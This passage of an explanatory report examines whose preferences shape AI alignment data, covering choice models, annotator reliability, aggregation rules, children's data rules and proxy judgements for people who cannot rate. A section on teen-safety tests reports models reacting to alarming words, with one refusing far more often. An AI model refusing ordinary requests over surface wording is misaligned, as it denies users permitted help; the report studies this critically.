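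These experiments only selected among existing models, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained new ones in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and asked each to rate five responses to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models on ratings from one group, and again on the same number of ratings from another.

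| Whose ratings the models learned from | What the researchers measured | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

The differences were small, roughly three to five percentage points, but statistically significant. They appeared only in the quality the models were trained on, so training on women's toxicity ratings did not noticeably change a model's emotional awareness. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while taking a majority vote reduced it by only 0.158.

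GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, scored the finished models. Those trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness, although Black participants had rated the same responses 44 per cent higher on that measure than white participants had. The scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard, which Black users might not share, so they do not show that white or liberal annotators make better models. To test this, the researchers would have had to ask members of each group which of the finished models they preferred.

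Changing the annotators also achieves little if they all have to choose from the same narrow range of answers, because the answer some of them want may be missing. Meta's researchers found that 21 language models, answering everyday requests in English, expressed values that matched only 41 per cent of the preferences in their YouGov survey. When a model produced four answers, in 60 to 80 per cent of cases none reflected traditional values, such as religion and family authority, or none reflected a concern with economic and physical security.

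The researchers then asked a model to write four answers with diverse values, and used a judging model in place of annotators to pick the answers that best fitted a particular value. Models trained on these more varied sets beat their original versions in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons, while models trained on ordinary sets barely learned the value. The YouGov survey also found wide differences within each country but similar patterns across countries, at least for everyday requests. Recruiting from more countries may therefore add less variety than a developer expects.

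Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Ali and colleagues tested what happens when a developer leaves out children, because all their participants were adults. Neither study lists disability among its background questions, so the results cannot show the effect of leaving out people with cognitive impairments. The evidence about older adults is also limited. Ali and colleagues found that people aged 51 to 60 rated responses 40.6 per cent less helpful than the youngest adults did, but they did not train separate models on different age groups.

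Researchers could run the same kind of experiment with 12-year-olds and with many people who have mild cognitive impairments, but not with hens, the dead or people who will be born in 2150. For these groups, the nearest substitute would be to train one model with a proxy's ratings and another without them. Comparing the two models would measure the proxy's influence, but not whether the proxy had judged the group's interests correctly.

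## How the statistics weight the people who are included

After a developer selects annotators, a statistical model turns their choices into scores. Two people who complete the same number of comparisons can affect those scores very differently, depending on how reliably each chooses and what the model assumes about their mistakes.

### The choice formula

The standard model assumes that people usually pick the output they value more, but not always:

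probability that person i picks a over b = 1 / (1 + exp(−βᵢ(r(a) − r(b))))

The rewards r(a) and r(b) score how much the person values each output. Only the difference between them matters, so adding five to every score changes nothing. The rationality parameter βᵢ measures how reliably person i picks the output with the higher reward.

Suppose an annotator compares the two replies about the father's driving, and values the driving assessment one unit more than taking away his keys. If her β is 2, she picks the assessment 88 per cent of the time. If it is 0.5, she picks it 62 per cent of the time, and if it is 0, she picks it half the time. As β rises towards infinity, the rate approaches 100 per cent.

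Most RLHF projects use a simpler version called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives everyone the same β. Both versions treat mistakes as random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that people also make systematic mistakes, for example when the wording of a question pushes most of them in the same direction.

### What one comparison is worth

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For the reward gap, the Fisher information from a single comparison is β²p(1−p), where p is the probability of picking *a*.

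As the estimated gap increases, the log of the probability of the observed choice changes at a rate of β(1−p) if she picked a, and −βp if she picked b. These rates average to zero. Their average square is pβ²(1−p)² + (1−p)β²p², which simplifies to β²p(1−p). The larger this number, the more each comparison narrows the estimate of the gap.

Suppose a reliable group has a β of 2, a less reliable group has a β of 0.5, and both compare only nearly equal outputs. Then p is about 0.5 and p(1−p) is about 0.25 for both groups.

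| | Reliable group | Less reliable group |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 90 | 10 |
| Information per comparison | 2² × 0.25 = 1 | 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0625 |
| Total information | 90 | 0.625 |
| Share of the data | 90% | 10% |
| Share of the information | 99.3% | 0.7% |

The less reliable group would need 1,440 comparisons to provide as much information as the other group's 90. If the groups value the outputs differently, and the developer fits one reward using the correct β for each group, the fitted gap is roughly the average of the two groups' gaps, weighted by how much information each group provides. If the developer gives everyone the same β, the smaller group's preferences get about 2.7 per cent of the weight, still less than its 10 per cent share. Each of its choices then counts in full, but they lean only slightly towards what its members prefer.

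This weighting makes sense if both groups are trying to judge the same fact, such as which advice prevents more crashes. It is harder to defend if the groups have different interests, because people who are tired or reading in a second language would have less influence over how the system treats them. The formula does not measure how much an output will affect anyone.

The less reliable group's disadvantage also depends on the outputs being nearly equal. If the gap is three units, someone with a β of 2 picks the better output 99.8 per cent of the time, so her choice reveals little about how much better it is. The information in her comparison is about 0.010, against 0.037 for someone with a β of 0.5. Annotators also make fewer mistakes when outputs differ more. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds that annotation quality depends on both the annotators'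 ability and the variety of the outputs. A developer could therefore show less reliable annotators more varied outputs instead of dropping them.

### Weak preferences and unreliable choices

Weighting people by reliability requires estimating β, which cannot be done from comparisons alone. An annotator with a β of 2 who values the assessment 0.5 units more than taking the keys will pick the assessment 73 per cent of the time. So will an annotator with a β of 0.5 who values it 2 units more, because β times the gap in value is 1 in both cases. The first annotator chooses more carefully but has a weaker preference between the two replies. More comparisons of the same two replies would not tell the annotators apart.

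One solution is to assume everyone shares the same rewards. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate shared rewards and a separate β for each worker. Doubling every reward and halving every β would fit the data equally well, so they fix the scale by setting the average reward to zero and the typical size of a reward to one. Their method worked well in tests with many spammers.

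However, assuming shared rewards is risky when people really disagree. In this model, β runs from 1 for an ideal annotator, through 0 for a spammer, to −1 for an "adversarial" worker who tends to pick the worse output. Suppose a few older drivers consistently disagree with a younger majority about advice on driving. An agreement test like the one for InstructGPT would have excluded these older drivers, but this model could give them a negative β, so that an output's score would fall each time one of them picked it.

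*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) avoids this by assuming that each rater follows the shared rewards with some probability and otherwise picks at random. The older drivers' choices would then have less influence but would not count against them, though the model would still wrongly treat their disagreement as carelessness.

Researchers can also look for evidence about β outside the comparisons. According to *RLHF-Blender* (2023), most assume a value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal and colleagues proposed calibrating β on tasks whose rewards the researchers already know, and found that overestimating it is especially harmful. Suppose a developer knows that two outputs differ by one unit, but not which is better. If the developer assumes that a person's β is 2, her choice favours the chosen output by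 odds of about 7 to 1. If her β is really 0.5, the odds should be less than 2 to 1, so the developer would treat a choice that could easily be a slip as strong evidence.

Calibration may not carry over from one task to another. A person who reliably spots arithmetic errors may be much less reliable at judging advice about an ageing parent. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are similar in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Annotators may split evenly between two replies because both are equally good, or because one has a dangerous flaw that few of them notice. The standard model would infer a small reward gap in both cases.

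Response times may help. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, Xing found that they carried information missing from the choices about the size of the gap. A developer would still need to allow for other reasons people answer slowly, such as poor eyesight.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what people want

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that the problem is worse if nobody knows what kinds of mistakes people make. In the paper, a "planner" is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour. The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

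For example, a woman who books her father a driving assessment may be good at planning and want him to be safe. Or she may want him to crash, but be so bad at planning that she does the opposite of what would achieve it. The theorem applies even if an observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. One very simple explanation is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour. The explanation that she wants the opposite of everything and always plans to fail is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds two minus signs.

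How simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it down. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation must be more complex than the silly ones because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

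The way out is to add what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable choice, and observation alone can't supply them. The choice formula with a positive β includes one, that more than half the time people pick the output they value more. This rules out the woman who always plans to fail, but it gives the wrong answer when people repeat a mistake. For example, a man who puts off the dentist every month would appear to prefer toothache to treatment.

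Researchers have tried weaker assumptions. Some model particular biases, such as impatience, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of biases may leave out important ones. They suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and thought. Another approach starts by assuming that people are roughly rational, then adjusts that assumption to fit their systematic mistakes.

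Evidence about how somebody reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call his bet. She may want his money and think her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident play, that his are stronger. She calls in either case, but an observer could tell the two apart from the steps that led to her decision, provided the observer knew what those steps meant.

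People interpret one another's behaviour all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some normative assumptions, but also cite a study in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. A developer who builds in ordinary human assumptions about motives therefore has to decide whose assumptions to use.

### One reward for people who disagree

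Even if every annotator chose perfectly, a single reward could misrepresent them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. The hidden context is often the identity of the person who made the choice.

"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of customers have high incomes and lose one unit of benefit each from reading about a grant they cannot get, while the other 20 per cent gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units per customer. But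 if everyone picks what they prefer, 80 per cent of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model scores mentioning it about 1.4 lower than leaving it out. The result would be the same if each low-income student gained 1,000 units, because a comparison does not record how strongly anyone prefers an option.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two outputs, the standard method ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and that the developer picks the pairs at random. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The two rankings agree if hidden context makes people's values vary in the same way for every output, but the Pell Grant does not meet that condition because it matters far more to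 some students than to others.

Borda count tends to favour compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as picking the response that no group strongly objects to, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average". This tendency did not protect the Pell Grant students, because with only two options Borda count is the same as majority rule.

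A compromise can also be worse on average than either side's first choice. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader:

| Summary | Readers who like long summaries | Readers who like short summaries | Readers with a mild taste for medium | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
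| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

If β is 1 for everyone, the medium summary wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so the model ranks it first even though it has the lowest average.

The ranking can also depend on which outputs the developer includes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user disagree about two responses, and a third response makes up 2 per cent of the options. Raising its share to 4 per cent reverses the order of the first two, although nobody's values have changed.

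The same rule can go wrong even when everyone agrees. Suppose A is better than B, which is better than C, but A's advantages are hard to see. Annotators pick A over B 55 per cent of the time, A over C 55 per cent of the time, and B over C 75 per cent of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but B wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average and A only 55 per cent, so the model ranks B first. Xing constructs a similar case and shows that uneven attention across comparisons is enough to cause the error.

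### Models that allow for disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible scores instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. When the researchers judged each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, one version of the new model did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 per cent.

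Judging outputs by their worst scores protects people who strongly object to something, but it could also give a small group something close to a veto. The range of scores also does not show who objects. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses hidden variables to represent differences between users, so that the model does not average over them. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for a system that cannot be improved for one group without making it worse for another.

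A developer can also keep more information about its annotators. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another by the same person is enough to approximately correct the result towards the average reward. They conclude that learning the best system for the average user without wasting much of the data would require separate reward models, which cost more to train. All of these methods can represent a minority only if the data include some of its members.

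### How consistent annotators are

These models also assume that annotators have preferences to find. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found that the same person had rated very similar material at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they counted, since a wider check of nearly 44,000 pairs gave 55 per cent.

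In 44 of the PRISM cases, the annotator had rated an identical reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The researchers judged that in 25 of these the annotator had no real preference. One, for example, rated the same greeting three different ways. In another 14, they thought the annotator had made up a preference on the spot. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem balanced or evasive. These labels are interpretations, since the researchers could not observe what the annotators were thinking.

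Wording also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and an equivalent request in different words 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17 per cent of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The finding that more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful uses a different measure. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the person has a settled view of the theme, while a ratio near 1 suggests that the theme made no difference to how much their ratings varied.

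This measure can penalise careful judgement. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy at 10 and a request to stalk a neighbour at 90 has varied her ratings for a good reason, but her ratio goes up. Some annotators the researchers counted as inconsistent may therefore have drawn distinctions that the others missed.

To see how this affects majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and checked whether most of them rated each prompt above 50. The figure of 18.6 per cent for changed verdicts comes from this test. Compared with panels from the full pool, panels from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The comparison did not include a random half, which might also have changed some verdicts.

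Among 97 PluriHarms annotators, personal traits such as age, education, income, ethnicity, politics and religion did not predict inconsistency. The theme of the prompts accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as differences between annotators did. The same person may therefore be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another, which a single β for each person cannot capture.

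The flat trend with age among adults does not show that children as young as eight would be as consistent. The model did not include cognitive impairment as a trait, and people who could not do the rating task would not have been annotators. The study therefore gives no estimate of β for these groups, and a low β would not show that they care less about the outcome.

Developers could measure consistency directly in some of these groups. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. This would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and many 12-year-olds could probably manage that.

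## Children

Children produce plenty of behaviour developers could learn from. They ask chatbots for help with homework, write stories, build things in video games and tell researchers what they think. Even babies look longer at some things than at others, and cry when something hurts. Little of this reaches preference data, mainly because adults have made rules that exclude it. Some of these rules protect children, and others reflect doubts about their judgement.

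Different kinds of evidence from children also show different things. If a ten-year-old asks a chatbot for the answer to a fractions problem, her request shows what she wants then, and a rating would show whether she liked the reply. Neither would show whether she learned how to do fractions. Her stated views could cover more, but they can be too general to train on. In a seven-country project that UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) lists among its resources, children hoped for safer, kinder and more inclusive digital futures. Most adults would express the same hopes but still disagree about whether the chatbot should give her the answer.

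### What American law lets a company keep

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says its children's privacy rule requires certain websites and online services to get a parent's consent before they collect, use or disclose personal information from a child under 13. The FTC amended the rule in 2025, and most of the new requirements took effect on 22 April 2026, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

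The amended rule requires a company to get separate consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In the Federal Register's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the Commission states that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. The separate consent requirement does not cover in-house use, and firms that only support a service's internal operations do not count as third parties.

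A company does not need this second consent for its own uses. Its online notice must list each purpose, the business need for keeping the information and a date for deleting it, and the company may not keep the information indefinitely. The Commission's examples include improving the service and personalising what children see. AI training is not among them, but improving a chatbot could easily involve training it.

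Suppose an eight-year-old practises reading aloud to an app. If the app's owner wants to sell his recordings to an AI laboratory, his mother can refuse and still let him use the app. If the owner wants to use the recordings to improve its own reading tutor, her single consent covers both collection and use, and the purpose appears in a notice she may never read. The rule therefore makes it easier for companies to learn from children who are already their customers. In both cases the mother decides, and her son's wishes have no formal role.

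### How chatbot companies treat minors' conversations

The American rule does not cover teenagers, so companies' own policies matter more for them. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be at least 18. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, the company enforces this in some US states using ages supplied by app stores. Other organisations can still build products for minors on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic tells them to add safeguards such as age verification.

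Google lets children under 13 use its Gemini chatbot in some countries if a parent switches it on. It does not offer these children the "Keep Activity" setting, which saves a user's conversations and lets the company train on them. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google does not train its models on conversations held with that setting off unless the user sends feedback. But Google said it would not train on any data from these children, according to Engadget's *Kids under 13 will soon get supervised access to Google Gemini*.

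OpenAI places users it believes are under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT. To identify them, it relies partly on a prediction from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they log on, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Parents can link their account to a teenager's and control whether the company may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. An earlier version of the company's help page, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed this permission as off by default. A later version, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, lists it as on. The teenager cannot change the setting while the accounts are linked, but either the parent or the teenager can unlink them. Because many people never change a default, the default setting could affect whether teenagers' conversations are used more than any argument about whether they should be.

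Some companies have withdrawn products instead. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, announced a ban on under-18s in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it developed a version for them (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). A ban removes a child's data but also much of the product's direct effect on her. If a company lets her use a chatbot but doesn't learn from her data, the chatbot still affects her, so someone else has to supply the evidence about what is good for her.

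### Competence and the age limit

Privacy does not explain every age limit. With a parent's consent, a developer could pay 15-year-olds to compare chatbot answers, but PRISM recruited only adults, and *PrivacyAlign* only people aged 21 or over. The best-known defence of such limits comes from the debate about voting. Voters have power over other people, so they should be able to understand the choices and judge them reasonably well. Most young children cannot, and testing everyone would be expensive and easy to abuse, so governments use age as a rough substitute. Tak Wing Chan and Matthew Clayton (2006), in *Should the Voting Age be Lowered to Sixteen?*, used British survey data on political interest, knowledge and consistency to argue against lowering the voting age.

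Claudio López-Guerra replies in *Democracy and Disenfranchisement* (2014) that this sets the wrong standard. He thinks a person has a claim to the vote if she can understand what voting is and benefit from being able to vote. Many children meet this condition well before 18. A nine-year-old who knows what an election is, cares who wins and minds being left out loses something when the state excludes her. This shows that she has a claim, but it doesn't show that her claim outweighs the effects of her vote on everybody else.

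In *Give Children the Vote* (2021), John Wall proposes abolishing the minimum voting age. Everyone would have a vote from birth, which a parent or guardian would cast until the child chose to claim it. This would include babies, whom López-Guerra's standard leaves out. It would also give parents more power, at least until their children claimed their votes. A father of four young children might cast five identical votes, and nobody could tell whether he had thought about what the children needed.

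Evidence suggests that teenagers reach adult ability sooner for some kinds of decision than for others. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. On tasks such as reasoning and memory, people reached adult levels at around 16. Self-restraint and resistance to immediate rewards kept developing past 18. Comparing two chatbot answers at a desk, with no friends watching, looks more like the reasoning and memory tasks.

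Austria lowered its voting age for national elections to 16 in 2007. *Voting at 16*, by Markus Wagner, David Johann and Sylvia Kritzinger (2012), found that under-18s there were less likely to vote than older people, but that lower ability or motivation did not explain the gap. Those who voted chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. Norway lowered the age to 16 in 20 municipalities for its 2011 local elections. Johannes Bergh (2013) found that 16- and 17-year-olds there were less politically mature than adults on his measures, and that having the vote had not changed this. In Scotland, Jan Eichhorn and Christine Huebner found that people who could first vote at 16 or 17 kept voting at higher rates into their twenties than those who had to wait until 18.

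Scotland and Wales already let 16-year-olds vote in devolved and local elections. The UK government announced in July 2025 that it would extend this to all UK elections in time for the next general election, and it introduced a bill to do so in February 2026.

These results weaken the case for excluding 16-year-olds, but they provide little evidence about seven-year-olds. Even for younger children, the competence argument is mainly about who should have authority. A seven-year-old is the best witness to whether a chatbot's explanation of her asthma inhaler frightened her, even though she should not decide its policy on medical advice. Treating her answer as evidence gives her no power over anyone, so a developer who excludes her needs a different reason, such as the risk of harming her during the study.

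### Adults answering for an imagined ten-year-old

When a child cannot answer, or adults will not let her, a parent is the obvious substitute. Parents know their own children well, but the amount they will pay to protect them also reflects the parents' own interests. Health economists use a more formal procedure, in which they ask adults in general.

The EQ-5D-Y is a questionnaire about children's health. It covers mobility, looking after oneself, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and feeling worried, sad or unhappy. The standard version has three levels for each, giving 243 possible health states. Children from about the age of eight can report their own state. To compare treatments, economists also need to know how bad each state is. Under the international protocol that Juan Manuel Ramos-Goñi and colleagues published in 2020, adults consider their views about a ten-year-old child and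 choose between pairs of health states. Their choices determine how much each part of a child's report matters.

In another task, which sets the scale, an adult compares ten years in a poor state of health with a shorter time in full health. If she finds the ten years as good as six healthy years, the state scores 0.6. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and states that people consider worse than death score below 0.

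Adults often answer differently for a child than for themselves. Stefan Lipman, Vivian Reckers-Droog and Simone Kreimeier discuss the consequences in *Think of the Children* (2021). Suppose an adult would give up four of her own ten years to avoid constant pain, but thinks it wrong to take more than two from a child. Life with that pain then scores 0.6 for her and 0.8 for the child, so a cure gains 0.4 quality-adjusted life years per year for her but only 0.2 for the child. Her reluctance to shorten a child's life makes relieving the child's pain seem half as valuable as relieving her own.

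Adults in different countries also disagree. The worst state, with severe problems in all five areas, scores 0.288 in the Japanese values and minus 0.691 in the Slovenian ones. This means the Japanese adults rated a child's life in that state as better than death, while the Slovenian adults rated it as worse. Differences in how people responded to the tasks may explain part of this gap.

In *Nothing About Us Without Us?*, Julie Ratcliffe and colleagues (2016) gave the same kind of choice task to samples of Australian adults and adolescents, using a similar measure called the Child Health Utility 9D. Adults gave more weight to moderate and severe pain, while adolescents gave more weight to being worried, sad or annoyed.

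A difference like that can change which treatment a health service funds. Suppose adults would subtract 0.40 from a health state's score for severe pain and 0.25 for severe sadness, while adolescents would subtract 0.30 and 0.35. One treatment cures the pain and another, at the same price, cures the sadness. The first gains 0.15 more a year under the adults' weights, but the second gains 0.05 more under the adolescents'. A developer who asks adults what a chatbot should do for an unhappy 14-year-old risks the same mistake, and asking more adults would not correct it.

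Adolescents' judgments about health are not automatically right. They may not have experienced severe pain, just as most adults have forgotten what it was like to be 14. Researchers are also reluctant to ask minors how many years of life they would give up for better health, so adolescents usually choose only between health states. Their choices show how much worse one problem is than another, but adults usually have to judge where each lies on the scale between full health and death.

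### The child now and the adult later

Children's values are still forming, so they are much more likely than adults to later disagree with what they want now. Better ways of asking them would not remove this difficulty. For example, a nine-year-old boy who hates practising the piano may want to stop, but at 30 he may be glad that his parents made him continue. If a system learned from what he wanted at nine, his older self might reasonably complain.

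Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults should protect choices that children can make only when they grow up. This explains why a chatbot might teach a child fractions when she asked only for the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a reminder steers a teenager towards step-by-step help when she seems to want a shortcut through an assignment. The reminder is a nuisance if judged by her present choices, but OpenAI expects it to help her learn.

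Asking the child in adulthood does not settle the matter, because upbringing shapes the answer. The boy who kept playing may grow up to love music, but if he had stopped, he might have been just as content loving football. Either way, he would approve of what his parents did. Feinberg recognised this circularity, and it is worse for an AI system that a child talks to every day for ten years. If the system helps form the child's values, it partly causes the child's approval at 20.

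Keeping a child's options open helps only up to a point, since time spent at the piano can't be spent playing football. It also treats childhood mainly as preparation. A child's boredom and fear count when they happen, even if she grows up to be grateful for the practice, and a child who dies at 12 never becomes the adult whose gratitude would have justified it.

A developer could at least collect the two kinds of evidence separately. It could ask 12-year-olds whether an answer was clear, kind or frightening, and ask people in their twenties which kinds of help they received as children they are now glad of or regret. Agreement between the two groups would be fairly good evidence, but if they disagree, somebody has to decide how much a child should give up now for the sake of the adult they will become, and neither group's answers can settle that.

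### Children as participants

Designers of children's technology have worked with children for decades. In *The Role of Children in the Design of New Technology* (2002), Allison Druin describes four roles for them. Users work with a finished product while adults watch, testers try prototypes, informants advise at various stages, and design partners take part throughout. Most of the evidence children leave in chatbot logs comes from the user role, which gives them the least influence over what adults decide to build.

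UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, has tried to involve children more. It invited children as well as adults to comment on its first draft guidance about AI in 2020. The third version, published in 2025, drew on a study with children and caregivers in 12 countries. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* sets out ten requirements, including safety, privacy and "inclusion of and for children". Privacy and inclusion can conflict, because the simplest way to protect children's data is not to collect it, which also stops a developer from learning what children think.

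In July 2026 UNICEF held a workshop in Geneva for 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. The participants agreed that children's voices mattered, but were unsure whether children should test AI systems, when to consult them and what safeguards they would need. Some wondered whether caregivers or synthetic data could take children's place. Participants also worried that approaches built around safety, such as bans, neglect children's other rights, including the rights to participate and to get information.

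Their caution is reasonable for some tests. Nobody should show a 13-year-old hundreds of replies about self-harm to find out which is worst. The caution is much less convincing for tests such as whether a chatbot's explanation of photosynthesis makes sense. Synthetic data would avoid the risk to children, but the company would still have to check it against answers from real children.

### Safety tests in which adults define the right answer

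Companies have moved faster on child safety, where experts and other adults usually set the standards. OpenAI bases its principles for under-18s on developmental science and expert advice. It now publishes tests of its models against teen-specific standards on subjects such as eating disorders and violence.

Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, tested six models on 43 requests about subjects such as alcohol, vaping and sex, and 75 ordinary requests for films or television series, with a note that the user was a teenager. Another language model judged whether each answer was suitable. All six models did worse on the ordinary requests. Qwen3.5-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, gave no unsuitable answers about the sensitive subjects, but 80 per cent of its answers to the ordinary requests were unsuitable, often because it recommended programmes rated for adults.

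The researchers then changed single words, for instance asking for an "explicit" film instead of a good one. Qwen3.5-27B's rate of unsuitable answers fell by 57.3 percentage points, largely because it refused more often, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose by at least 57 points. The models seem to have reacted more to alarming words than to the user's age, which is a serious weakness if the age is what makes an answer unsafe.

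The test depends on the judge's idea of what suits a teenager. Three language models gave the same verdict on 85.3 per cent of a sample of answers, which shows that they apply similar standards but not that the standards are right. "Teenager" also covers a wide range of ages. In the United States a 17-year-old can see an R-rated film without an adult, but a 13-year-old cannot. A parent, a film classifier and a 16-year-old might each draw the line differently, and the study included no judgements from any of them.

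In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from examples of good behaviour, to train a model to answer children. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the examples, half for adults and half for children, in reply to prompts from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. A classifier then learned to tell GPT-5.1's answers from the model's own, using eight features that included length, topic, helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer for a child received a higher reward the more it resembled GPT-5.1's answers for children.

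After training on the examples and then on this reward, the model beat its original version in 91.5 per cent of the untied comparisons for children. In one conversation about using a pipe as a weapon, the original model suggested a baton, a spear and a club, while the trained model refused and proposed exercise or talking to a trusted adult. Most parents would prefer the trained model's answer. Google's Gemini judged the comparisons, so the experiment checked GPT-5.1's representation of a child against Gemini's. Nobody asked children whether they understood the answers or would have gone to a trusted adult after reading them.

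## People with cognitive impairments

The usual ways of recruiting annotators tend to exclude adults with cognitive impairments, even when developers have no rule against them. Many would fail a screening test or give up on the instructions, and others live in institutions where no one recruits annotators.

The evidence that people with cognitive impairments leave about their values depends on when the impairment began and how long it lasts. A woman with a lifelong intellectual disability has made no choices from before the impairment, but the people around her have seen the choices she has made throughout her life. People with dementia have usually made decades of ordinary adult decisions before it began, and some have left an advance directive, a set of instructions about future medical care. A brain injury can suddenly change someone's tastes as well as their abilities after they have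 already left a full record of choices. Temporary incapacity, for example from delirium, may last only days, and the person can then say whether others guessed their wishes correctly. It is also common. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key medical decisions arise.

### Failing the task without lacking a preference

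An annotator who picks reply A half the time and reply B the other half may have no preference between them. Or she may have a strong preference but forget the first reply while reading the second, or always press the right-hand button. In the standard choice model, all three look like a rationality parameter near zero.

Fellinger, Dall and colleagues (2020), in *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life in individuals*, tried to separate the two problems. They worked with 61 deaf adults in Austria who had intellectual disabilities, translating eight standard questions about quality of life into simple sign language and using five smiley faces for the answers. A pilot with three people showed that participants could not answer the questions alone on a computer, although other deaf adults had managed a similar version. Interviewers therefore signed the questions face to face,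 starting with practice questions and giving scripted examples to anyone who seemed unsure.

Twelve of the 61 people still lacked the basic understanding they needed. But 41 gave complete answers twice, six months apart, and the two sets agreed fairly well (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). These 41 had scored like children aged about 3 to 12 on a non-verbal intelligence test.

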